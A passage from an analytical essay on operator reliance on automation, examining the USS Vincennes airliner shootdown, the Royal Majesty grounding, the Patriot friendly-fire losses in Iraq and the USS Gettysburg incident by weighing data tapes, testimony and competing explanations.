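| Last minute before launch | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots (identification supervisor) |
| 10 miles, missiles leaving | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet (military-radio operator) |
| 10 miles, missiles leaving | 12,950 feet, climbing | 10,000 feet, descending (tactical information coordinator) |
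| Missiles hitting | 13,500 feet at 8 miles | 7,000 feet at 6 miles (missile operator) |
| Transponder | Mode III 6760 only | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 (identification supervisor) |

Crew members tended to remember the airliner as higher than it was when it was farther away, and remembered it as lower than it was when it was close. The military-radio operator's two altitude figures imply a descent of 4,200 feet between 25 and 10 miles away, but the tapes show a climb of 4,550 feet over the same distance.

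That operator's memory is hard to reconcile with the warnings broadcast on his own frequency. A portable recorder captured those warnings, which gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000. A warning on the civilian frequency at 20 miles gave 10,000 feet. So people in the room were reading aloud the correct altitudes, which analysts later found in the computer, at least until about two minutes before the missiles hit.

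The tapes are much better evidence than the crew's memories. The head of the Aegis office at the Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia said the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with. The tapes contain two separate altitude measurements. The ship's radar put the airliner at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit, and the airliner's own transponder had reported 12,900 feet three seconds earlier. The two differ by 600 feet, but both show a continuous climb, as did the equipment of the frigate USS Sides.

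The witnesses' accounts were not independent. Interviews did not begin until July 6, but the Vincennes had sent a written report on the afternoon of the shootdown that described a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots. Several people later remembered 7,800 feet, and some of them may have been recalling the report or what other witnesses had said.

The airliner did fall through 7,800 feet, about 33 seconds after the missiles hit, and Fogarty concluded that this was the altitude the air-controller supervisor remembered seeing at 6 miles. That reading came too late to explain the reports of a descent before Rogers fired.

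### The report of a descent

The altitudes Rogers heard were correct until about 6:53:45, when the airliner was roughly 15 miles away. After that they were wrong, and the error passed through three people.

The reports of a descent began with the tactical information coordinator. He had started calling out the aircraft's range whenever there was a gap on the command circuit, because he feared the officers would focus on the surface battle and forget "the guy coming in". Somewhere between 15 and 12 miles, he began to report that the aircraft was losing altitude. By the end he was reportedly yelling. His own readout would have shown the altitude rising, and Crist concluded that he could not have been reading it. The Navy's medical officers suggested scenario fulfillment, in which a person unconsciously interprets new data to fit a story they already believe.

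It is unclear exactly when the coordinator first reported a falling altitude. Fogarty's investigation put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The coordinator testified that he made the report at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. According to the tapes, the airliner was still more than 11 miles away when Rogers turned the key, so if the coordinator's distances were right, all of these reports came too late to affect Rogers. But the coordinator may have remembered the distances as poorly as he remembered the altitudes. Fogarty did not list the internal circuit he used among those recorded, so the tapes cannot show when he made the reports.

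The air-warfare officer accepted the report and passed it to Rogers as fact. In an endorsement that the U.S. Department of Defense released with Fogarty's findings, Crist wrote that a quick look at the readout in front of this officer would have shown the altitude increasing. That may be slightly too strong, because Fogarty's description of the readout mentions altitude but not rate of climb, so the officer might have needed two looks to see the direction. Still, one look at a figure around 12,000 feet should have made him question the report of a steep dive.

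The evidence that he did not look is his own testimony and his repetition of the error. The ship's tapes did not preserve what he, Rogers or the officer running the surface battle did at their consoles, but his testimony is fairly plain. He said he had come to realize that data "doesn't mean anything" to him, because he reacted to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said, and he had to make a "split second recommendation".

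His two explanations have different implications for the claim about overload. If he skipped the check because he had no time, the airliner would have been saved on a quieter day, but if he skipped it because he trusted the men, he might have accepted the same report even then. Both explanations could be true. He was certainly busy, since Rogers had made him the main adviser on air threats as well as the person who talked to Less's staff by radio about both battles. Fogarty thought this combination made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. The internal circuits were so busy that people had trouble getting information across, and the crew had to switch circuits when one deteriorated.

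Rogers had put his best air-warfare officer in the seat beside him, which left the ordinary air-defense post to the inexperienced officer who had trouble with the engage button. Crist thought this removed a second check on the operators' reports, but that Rogers could not have foreseen the problem because the arrangement had worked in training.

Rogers, the last in the chain, had his screen and selected track on the boats and relied on what the air-warfare officer told him. He testified that the reported descent was only one piece of information among many. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter either way, since the aircraft was still flying toward the ship and had not answered. He also wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, but thought senior air-defense officers should confirm a report this important.

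The two commanders also disagreed about blame. Crist issued the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe recommended against it, and the secretary of defense had it withdrawn.

None of this looks much like automation bias, since the air-warfare officer relied on a colleague's word and did not check the computer's output.

### If the captain had used only the computer

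Fogarty found that Aegis had performed as designed. He also wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if he had relied only on information from the ship's computer system.

The finding is plausible. The computer was tracking an aircraft that was climbing steadily, sending a civilian code and flying inside a civilian corridor. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

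But the evidence supports only "might." The same computer showed an aircraft from a military airfield heading straight for the ship. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and would probably have done nothing differently. He pointed out that attackers can use a civilian code or none, and that Iranian F-4s had threatened American ships on April 18 without sending a code all day. He also wrote that an aircraft was low enough to attack even at 13,000 feet and nine miles.

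It also matters which part of the computer system Rogers would have been using. The large screens displayed the label "F-14", because an operator had typed it in, and did not display altitude. A captain who relied only on those screens would have seen his crew's mistake without the best evidence against it. Fogarty's finding makes more sense for the text readouts, which Rogers was not in the habit of using. (Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider an option to show altitude on the large screens.)

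The finding counts against the simple claim that overload makes operators rely too much on their displays. This crew was severely overloaded, and Fogarty thought the captain might have done better by relying on the computer more. Overload may well have reduced checking, but the senior officers then relied on what other people told them.

### The first official statements

That August, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* listed four errors in Crowe's first public account of the shootdown. Crowe had said that the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal air corridor, and that electronic signals indicated an F-14. Fogarty found that it was flying at between 400 and 475 miles per hour, above 10,000 feet, climbing, and inside the corridor.

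The investigators accepted that the ship had picked up a military code, but they found that the airliner had not sent it. The newspaper therefore went a little too far in reporting that there was no evidence of a military transponder.

Crowe's figures closely match the crew's account. The ship's report gave a speed of 445 knots, about 512 miles per hour, and an altitude of 7,800 feet, which is within the range Crowe gave. The laboratory at Dahlgren did not receive the data tapes until July 6, so the earliest statements could only have come from what people aboard remembered and reported.

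A fifth error was Crowe's statement at a press conference that the Vincennes had been in international waters, which Cox notes he later publicly admitted was incorrect. The ship had entered Iranian territorial waters while pursuing the boats, but the Pentagon cut this from the first public version of Fogarty's report. Less did not know the ship was in Iranian waters when he gave permission to open fire on the boats. The ship's radio warnings to the airliner had also described the Vincennes as operating in international waters.

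## The USS Vincennes: competing explanations of the error

The operator probably misidentified the aircraft as an F-14 because the equipment was picking up a military code from the airfield. It is much less clear why, a few minutes later, the tactical information coordinator reported that a climbing aircraft was losing altitude. Fogarty thought the coordinator's mind had distorted the data, or that someone had confused distance with altitude. Rogers thought his crew had looked up the wrong aircraft. Other writers have focused more on how Rogers organized and commanded the ship, or on the type of ship.

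### Scenario fulfillment

In the report released by the U.S. Department of Defense, Fogarty suggested that stress, fixation on a single task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have been important factors. On this account, the report of a military code convinced the coordinator that the aircraft was an F-14, and scenario fulfillment then led the coordinator to interpret later data to fit that belief. Crist agreed, and quoted the view that in such a state "the mind may reject incongruent data".

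Rogers disagreed and cited a Navy medical team in support. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) reports that the team thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them very experienced with the equipment, would all distort what they saw in the same way. The team found no sign of mental illness in the crew and recommended no changes.

Fogarty cannot have relied on the opinion that Rogers quotes, because he signed his report on July 28 and the team that gave that opinion left on August 7, after three days with the crew. Either the Navy sent two teams or the same doctors wrote a second opinion. Roberts treats this team as the one that advised Fogarty, in which case the team seems to have contradicted itself.

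The team's remark would be a strong objection if the five operators had made their mistakes independently. Suppose each had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly thinking that the altitude was falling. Five independent operators would all make this mistake once in 100,000 times. But if four of them believe whatever the fifth one shouts, the chance is still one in ten. Crowe noted that three others had supported the coordinator's belief, but that it wasn't clear they had reached it independently. So scenario fulfillment may only have to explain one man's error. (The military-radio operator said he had also reported a descent, on a different circuit and at more than 20 miles. The operator of the civilian distress radio did not remember hearing any such report on that circuit.)

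The timing is a bigger problem for scenario fulfillment. Since about 6:50, the coordinator had believed the aircraft was an F-14, yet he correctly remembered its altitude as 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, more than two minutes later. If his belief distorted his readings, it is unclear why they stayed accurate for so long and then reversed within half a minute. His stress may have risen sharply as the aircraft got close. But scenario fulfillment would fit an error at 30 miles just as well as one at 12, so it describes the mistake more than it explains it.

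### A reused track number

Rogers's explanation depends on how ships share radar data. Ships on the same data link give each aircraft a track number that they all use to refer to it. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with Rogers, sets out what he believes went wrong.

The Vincennes's computer gave the airliner the number 4474. The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, also detected the airliner and entered it as 4131. Aegis matched the two numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. The destroyer USS Spruance, outside the Gulf, then assigned 4474 to an A-6, an American attack jet that was descending and gaining speed. A British ship, HMS Manchester, joined the data link and passed on the A-6's track. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What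 is 4474 doing?" Someone typed the number into a console instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and the console showed 4474 descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

Cox presents much the same story as fact and gives the speed as 450 knots. He says the answer was "true, but for the wrong aircraft".

The ship's tapes support part of this. During the minute that began at 6:52, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner was much closer, north-northeast of the ship, at about 10,000 feet or lower and 360 knots. So the number now belonged to another aircraft, and somebody aboard the Vincennes looked at that aircraft at about the time Rogers says he asked. Its speed is also close to the 445 knots in the ship's first written report, whereas the tapes never show the airliner going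 faster than 385. Scenario fulfillment doesn't easily explain the 445-knot figure.

The tapes do not establish the rest. A single altitude reading can't show whether an aircraft was descending, and the log does not identify this one as an A-6. Fogarty's released timeline does not include Rogers's question or the answer, and the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. Dotterway had no testimony from the operator who selected the track. Cox lists Fogarty's investigation and a 2012 history by David Crist among his sources, but does not say which of them supports the exchange.

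Fogarty wrote that a "track crossover problem did not occur", reasoning that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That finding does not rule out Rogers's account, which requires 4474 to have passed from one aircraft to another. Roberts reports Rogers's claim that Fogarty's team received a briefing on the track numbers, but she found no evidence that the team used it in the final report.

Dotterway also made a statistical argument, plotting 15 readings from the tapes against 18 altitudes that crew members remembered. The memories that were close to the tapes suggested a climbing aircraft, and most of those that were far off suggested a descending one. Since one aircraft cannot climb and descend at once, she concluded that the crew had seen data from two. This does not follow, because she had sorted the memories by how wrong they were, and a false belief that the airliner was descending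 would have produced the same pattern without a second aircraft.

The distances are the most serious difficulty. The readout that gave track 4474's altitude would also have shown a distance of 110 miles. The coordinator remembered reporting distances between 11 and 9 miles, which fit the airliner and can't have come from the other aircraft's readout. Track 4474 had probably also disappeared by the time the coordinator first reported a descent. It dropped out of the system forty seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 6:53:45 at the latest, and the first report of a descent came at roughly that time.

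A US Naval Institute article written five years after the shootdown makes a different objection. Before the second aircraft appeared on his crew's displays, Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, so that aircraft cannot have caused that decision. This is correct, but he let the airliner pass the 20-mile point and made a new decision about two minutes later, which the confusion could have influenced.

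Rogers's explanation is therefore most plausible in a limited form. A wrong answer at 20 miles may have given the crew the idea of a fast, descending aircraft, and the coordinator may then have applied that idea to the airliner. This version requires some scenario fulfillment as well as the number mix-up, and no record confirms the first step.

### Range mistaken for altitude

Fogarty also suggested a much simpler explanation, that in the excitement the coordinator may have called out only distances, which his listeners took for altitudes. Or he may have swapped the two figures when he read them from his display.

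The table compares the altitudes on the tapes with what a listener would have understood by taking each mile for a thousand feet.

| Distance from ship | Altitude on the tapes | Distance heard as altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 15 miles | about 11,000 feet | 15,000 feet |
| 12 miles | 12,370 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet |
| 8 miles | 13,500 feet | 8,000 feet |

The mix-up makes a climb look like a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which according to Crist is exactly the rate the coordinator reported. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

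The fit is worse farther out, since at 15 miles the mix-up would have put the aircraft at 15,000 feet, higher than any altitude the crew reported. The mix-up also does not explain the 445 knots. If the coordinator misread his own display, he must have made the same mistake several times in a row. Nobody recorded the circuit, so there is no way to check whether he said "ten miles", "ten thousand feet" or just "ten".

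Still, this explanation assumes less than the others do. It requires an ordinary slip on a crowded voice circuit, but not a second aircraft or an unusual state of mind. Fogarty called it "entirely possible" but did not pursue it, though it probably deserved more attention.

### The watch and the captain

A single check could have caught any of these mistakes, but the way Rogers had arranged his officers made such a check less likely. Fogarty found that the inexperienced officer in the air-defense post had become little more than a console operator and had not completed the formal qualification for the job. The coordinator saw that officer as a weak leader, so he took on a leading role himself, and everyone accepted his reports. The Vincennes had also left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises that were normally part of the preparation.

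This explains how an error could spread better than it explains how the error began. Fogarty still judged the crew adequately trained. Dotterway reached a similar conclusion more abstractly, by diagramming the incident as feedback loops that either amplify or correct a deviation. She found only one corrective loop. The count depends on how the analyst divides up the events, but the diagram does show that few of the crew were in a position to contradict the coordinator.

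Other critics blame Rogers for being too aggressive. The US Naval Institute article relies heavily on David Carlson, who commanded the Sides. On June 2, a month before the shootdown, the Vincennes moved close to an Iranian frigate whose crew was searching a merchant ship, as international law allowed. Carlson's predecessor protested when Rogers ordered the Sides to join in, and headquarters told Rogers to back off. Sailors on the Sides began calling the Vincennes "Robocruiser". The article also says that on July 3 the Iranian gunboats did not turn toward the Vincennes until 6:42, a minute after Rogers received permission to fire on them.

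If this is right, Rogers was partly responsible for his own shortage of time. The article argues that he could have had longer to assess the situation if he had not spent half an hour heading toward the boats at top speed. That matters for any theory about overload, because much of the information the crew had to handle then resulted from a decision to seek a fight, and would have whatever screens they had.

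But the captain's aggressiveness does not by itself explain why a petty officer misreported an altitude. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was less than 12 miles away, which is hard to reconcile with eagerness to shoot it down. The article quotes him as saying, "We weren't leaning on our toes trying to create a problem". Fogarty found that the gunboats had fired on the American ships. Carlson was a public critic of Rogers, so his account of Rogers's character should be read with some caution.

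### Did the altitude error matter?

Crist thought the final report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the issue. If Crowe was right, the coordinator's mistake is puzzling but does not explain the shootdown.

Fogarty listed 16 grounds for Rogers's decision, and the descent was only part of one of them. This supports Crowe.

On the other hand, Rogers knew most of the others when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and he held his fire. By the time he turned the key, he had also heard that it was descending, which supports Crist. But the aircraft had also come closer. Iran had Maverick missiles, which an aircraft could launch from up to 13 miles away, and the airliner came within that range at about the time the coordinator began to report a descent. Because the two changes were almost simultaneous, we cannot tell from the record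 which one persuaded Rogers, and he may not have known himself.

### A failed ship with working equipment

Rochlin thought the Navy's investigators should have asked why the information Rogers got from his crew was so far from reality, instead of whether that information justified his decision.

He did not accept stress as an explanation either. He saw no evidence that the Vincennes's crew was under more stress than any crew should expect in battle. He considered a ship that cannot operate correctly in those conditions "a failure as a weapons system", even if all its electronics and missiles work. He compared the Navy's satisfaction with Aegis to calling an operation successful when the patient died.

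Rochlin explains the error using the political scientist Martin Landau's distinction between *control* and *management*. Control requires a model that covers every situation an organization will meet, so that it can compare events with the model and correct any deviation. Management means accepting that some uncertainty will remain and revising a rough model as events unfold, as an outfielder does when drifting back under a fly ball. In Rochlin's view, the Vincennes's equipment and training had prepared its crew for control, and when a situation arose that the model did not cover, they kept following the script they had already begun.

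Rochlin had also watched crews train for combat aboard American aircraft carriers. There, a tactical officer combined information from many sources into one picture of the battle. He argued that on the Vincennes, the tactical officer had become just another source of information. The captain, who had to decide whether to let the system fire, was "an authority rather than an expert".

Rochlin's standard is sensible for judging a warship but less useful for finding a cause. He wrote that if a system fails to produce the right outcome, "it has failed as a system", which makes every accident a system failure by definition and doesn't identify the part that needs fixing. His claim about control is more informative, because it implies that a crew with less automated equipment should cope better with the unexpected. Rochlin believed the Sides had shown this on the same morning.

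### The comparison with the USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had a much simpler command system. Its captain, Carlson, judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere. Rochlin wrote that the high-technology system had failed to identify the aircraft correctly "in precisely the same circumstances" in which the low-technology one had succeeded.

Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the crew of the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was going to pass their ship instead of flying straight at it. Rochlin himself says later in the paper that the Sides was a less attractive target and under less pressure. The Elmer Montgomery might have made a better comparison, since it was in the gun battle and, like the Sides, was a frigate, but its radar never picked up the airliner.

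Carlson also seems to have understood less than Rochlin gives him credit for. Both Rochlin and Cox say that he took the aircraft for an airliner. But in his interview for the US Naval Institute article, Carlson said he had judged that an F-14 was no threat because it was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Fogarty attributed similar reasons to him, including the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. So Carlson reached the right decision without correcting the misidentification of the aircraft as an F-14.

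Some of his crew did correct it. At about 6:51 an operator on the Sides read the aircraft's transponder code and concluded that it was a pilgrim flight. He remembered that he and a colleague told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson found out only after the Vincennes had fired. This considerably weakens Rochlin's contrast, since poor communication also kept the correct identification from reaching the captain of the less automated ship in time.

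The comparison does show that the available data were good enough to tell that the aircraft was climbing. The Sides was on the data link, and according to the US Naval Institute article, Carlson and his officers saw virtually the same information as Rogers had on his large screens. Carlson, who had no battle to fight, noticed the climb. Workload could explain the difference, but so could the captains' temperaments or how their crews were organized.

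### Trusting Aegis from a distance

When Carlson heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, Carlson was astonished and went through his own reasoning again. Then he began to doubt himself, because Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team. Carlson thought, "He must know something I don't know", and did not challenge the decision. He gave this account four years later, while publicly criticizing Rogers, but it is probably honest on this point because it makes Carlson look worse. He said he bore some responsibility and should have pushed for a re-evaluation.

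Less, the task force commander, also deferred. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis among the reasons he agreed to the engagement.

This is the clearest sign in the case of the first half of glass-cockpit syndrome, trusting the computer too readily. But Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an F-14. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to judge this themselves. Carlson and Less heard a conclusion that people had reached, and trusted it partly as if it had come from the computer.

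The second half of the syndrome fits the Vincennes better, because the crew neglected displays that were correct. They may have done so because they had too much to read, but the air-warfare officer cited trust in his colleagues as well as lack of time. After visiting an Aegis mock-up, Crowe concluded that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays. He described his own eyes as inexperienced, but his impression supports the idea that the displays made checking harder than it should have been.

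If Rogers's story about the track number is true, the first half of the syndrome also applies to the Vincennes. In that case, someone consulted the computer, received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft, and passed it on without noticing the distance beside it.

None of this strongly supports the claim that overload makes operators rely too much on their displays. Carlson deferred to Aegis although he was not in the battle, and the only possible example of a busy crew trusting a display too readily, involving track 4474, is disputed.

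### What one case can show

Roberts used the shootdown to examine how investigators reconstruct decisions made in combat. She was the principal adviser for Dotterway's thesis, so her favorable view of its methods is not independent, but she did not claim to know which explanation was right. She was concerned that investigations must trade accuracy against speed. Fogarty signed his report 25 days after the shootdown, with the conflict between the tapes and the crew's memories unresolved. Roberts also warned that a timeline can mislead, because an earlier event does not necessarily cause a later one.

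Roberts then traced what happened to Fogarty's suggestion that stress "may have played a major role". In October, the five psychologists, who had read his report and its endorsements, told Congress that predictable failures of judgment under stress had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown. Congress then funded research into decisions under stress, and the resulting studies cited the Vincennes as an example. By Roberts's account, people became more confident in the explanation without any new evidence for it. The October hearing also introduced glass-cockpit syndrome to the public, so the shootdown provides little independent support for the idea.

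Roberts cites a *Newsweek* report that Fogarty's team never interviewed commanders aboard the Forrestal, the A-6's aircraft carrier. Those commanders might have been able to say whether one of their jets was descending at 6:52.

A perfect reconstruction could show that a trained crew with correct data in front of it can still act on a false report, which is enough to refute the idea that accurate displays prevent such errors. But it could not show that stress made the error more likely. For that, researchers would need to compare how often equally stressed crews and calm crews would have misread the altitude.

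## Other accidents, pilot surveys and accident rates

Nobody has made that comparison for crews in combat, but other accidents happened at very different levels of workload. The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had little to do on the calm evening in 1995 when the ship ran aground. Patriot missile crews may have had only seconds to decide when they shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in December 2024 when they fired on two of the carrier's jets. If overload were the main reason people rely too much on their displays, the cruise ship's officers should have relied on theirs least.

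### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. At 10:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. There were no injuries, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is the official report. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

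The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna began to separate from its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip on it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. However, investigators could not establish why it came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not allow for wind or current. A wind of about 16 knots from the east-northeast pushed the ship sideways, and in 33 hours it drifted 17 miles off its track.

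The receiver had four ways of signaling the change:

- It chirped for one second, in the chart room behind the bridge.
- It displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high for the rest of the voyage. They meant that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning.
- It marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's designers had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks, so they had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark.
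- It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The main console therefore kept showing the ship on its track. As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would sound an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 meters. But once the cable was loose, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly even though both were wrong.

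The officers repeated this mistake by hand when they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to match the console.

The ship had a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from radio stations on land, independently of GPS, and it showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The second officer said he considered it a backup and did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off its track at 5 p.m., and Loran-C should have put it well to the west. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

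During the last four hours, the officers also had evidence from outside the ship.

| Time | Cue | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 to 7:20 p.m. | A radar target appeared where he expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | Took it for that buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it. It was probably a buoy marking a wreck, 15 miles from the right one |
| About 8:30 | A lookout reported a yellow light, then both lookouts reported high red lights | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing more |
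| 8:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship, giving a position far from the lanes | Apparently did not answer |
| Before 9:45 | The second buoy did not appear | Told the master he had seen it |
| Soon after 10:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | Acknowledged the report and did nothing more |

The red lights were probably on radio towers on Nantucket, which are normally too far away to see from the shipping lanes. The second officer explained his false report about the buoy by saying that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. He had also shortened the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. At 12 miles, Nantucket would have been on the screen. The depth alarm could have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in port.

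These officers trusted the map on the console, which was wrong, and neglected the Loran-C receiver and the small letters on the GPS receiver, which were right. They were not busy. The sea was calm, visibility was at least 10 miles, and the second officer had two lookouts to help him. He had slept for about seven hours the night before and napped for two more before his evening watch.

It is fair to call them complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard. They went to the chart room every hour anyway, and both receivers were there. If comparing the receivers took half a minute, an hourly check would have taken less than 20 minutes over the whole voyage, which is little time for a ship carrying 1,509 people toward some of the most dangerous shoals on the coast.

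The officers had some reason to trust the GPS. It had been reliable for more than three years, and the failures they knew about had been obvious. When buildings or the ship's own structure blocked the satellites, the map on the radar screen jumped around and the position alarm usually sounded. The officers probably concluded that if they noticed nothing wrong, the GPS was working, which had been a safe assumption during earlier failures but was wrong this time. Four months before the accident, the company had moved the antenna to reduce these interruptions. The crew then complained about them much less, so they had fewer reminders that the GPS could fail.

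Low trust might not have been enough to save the ship. Plotting a position every hour from noon one day to ten the next evening means looking at the GPS receiver more than 30 times. All the officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but none remembered seeing the letters. This is good evidence for Parasuraman and Manzey's point that people can look at information without taking it in.

The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, followed by poor training, deficiencies in the design of the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. Boredom could also have contributed. The autopilot's manual included a warning that the navigator might lose interest in overseeing the system if it worked faultlessly. But the board did not measure how bored the officers were, and officers with more to do might have missed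 the same two small abbreviations.

### The Patriot shootdowns

US Patriot missiles shot down two aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Three crew members died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, wrote in a short public summary of its classified report on the Patriot system's performance that the system had identified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The computer's output was therefore wrong, unlike on the Vincennes.

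The board described the operating procedure as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the war the designers had planned for, in which many missiles would arrive at once and people would be too slow to judge each one. In Iraq, however, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

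That ratio strongly affects how far operators should trust the software. Suppose it identifies every enemy missile and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on only 1 sortie in 10,000. With 9 missiles and 41,000 sorties, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. With 1,000 missiles and 1,000 sorties, only about 1 alarm in 10,000 would be false. Software that is safe to obey in one war could therefore be dangerous to obey in the next, and no amount of practice in the first war would reveal this to its operators.

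The real figures are close to the invented ones. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory assessed the human side of the shootdowns because an Army commander was alarmed that 18% of Patriot engagements, two of the 11, had hit friendly aircraft. The other nine engagements were against missiles.

It is less clear that the operators ignored anything. The system that identifies aircraft by coded radio signals performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own battalion headquarters, so an operator who doubted the computer may have had nothing better to consult. If so, following the computer was not a commission error. The board did not settle this in its public summary, where it wrote that there is often too little data to determine exactly what failed.

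Training may have made the operators less able to judge for themselves. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who control Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". This resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, although the Army's choice of exercises contributed at least as much as the automation.

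The crews' workload is also hard to describe. There were about 60 Patriot batteries and only nine enemy missiles, so most crews must have spent most of the war waiting. In automatic mode, an operator had about fifteen seconds to veto an engagement, as Cummings and colleagues noted. That is severe time pressure, but the operator did not necessarily have a lot of information to process. A crew might accept a false classification in those seconds because it had too much to read, had nothing else to read, or had learned from its instructors to accept it.

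The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended better identification equipment, better links between air-defense systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. These other measures probably matter more, since being able to overrule the computer does little for an operator who has no independent information. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after the Americans mistook it for an enemy one, so misidentification was not limited to Patriot's software.

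### USS Gettysburg: the faults

The newest of these investigations is the Navy's report on the Gettysburg, released in December 2025. Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser, and it ran air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Early on December 22, 2024, its crew mistook returning F/A-18 jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at two of them within about a minute. The two men in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

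Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote the 152-page report at length. The equipment problems in the report are distinct from people's responses to them, but closely connected.

| Problem with the equipment | What people did or believed |
|---|---|
| The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which reads coded replies from friendly aircraft, kept failing intermittently | The crew did not properly report the faults to their superiors, and the sailors on watch did not know about them |
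| Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had worked badly for weeks and was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time, more than two hours before the shootdown | The crew believed it was working |
| The early-warning aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar | The ship reduced its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing |

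The faults explain why the jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the combat information center had changed while the jets were returning, and nobody had told the new operators about the IFF malfunction.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this missing information could matter. Suppose nine out of ten contacts approaching the carrier are friendly aircraft and the rest are missiles, which never send a friendly reply. If the IFF system works and misses only 1 in 100 friendly replies, a contact with no recorded reply has about a 92% chance of being a missile. If the system is faulty and misses half of all friendly replies, the chance is only about 18%. A crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working can therefore reason correctly from the screen and still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

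### USS Gettysburg: the judgment

The faults do not fully explain the decision to fire. The investigators blamed the captain, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Washington Times says that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators found that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover.

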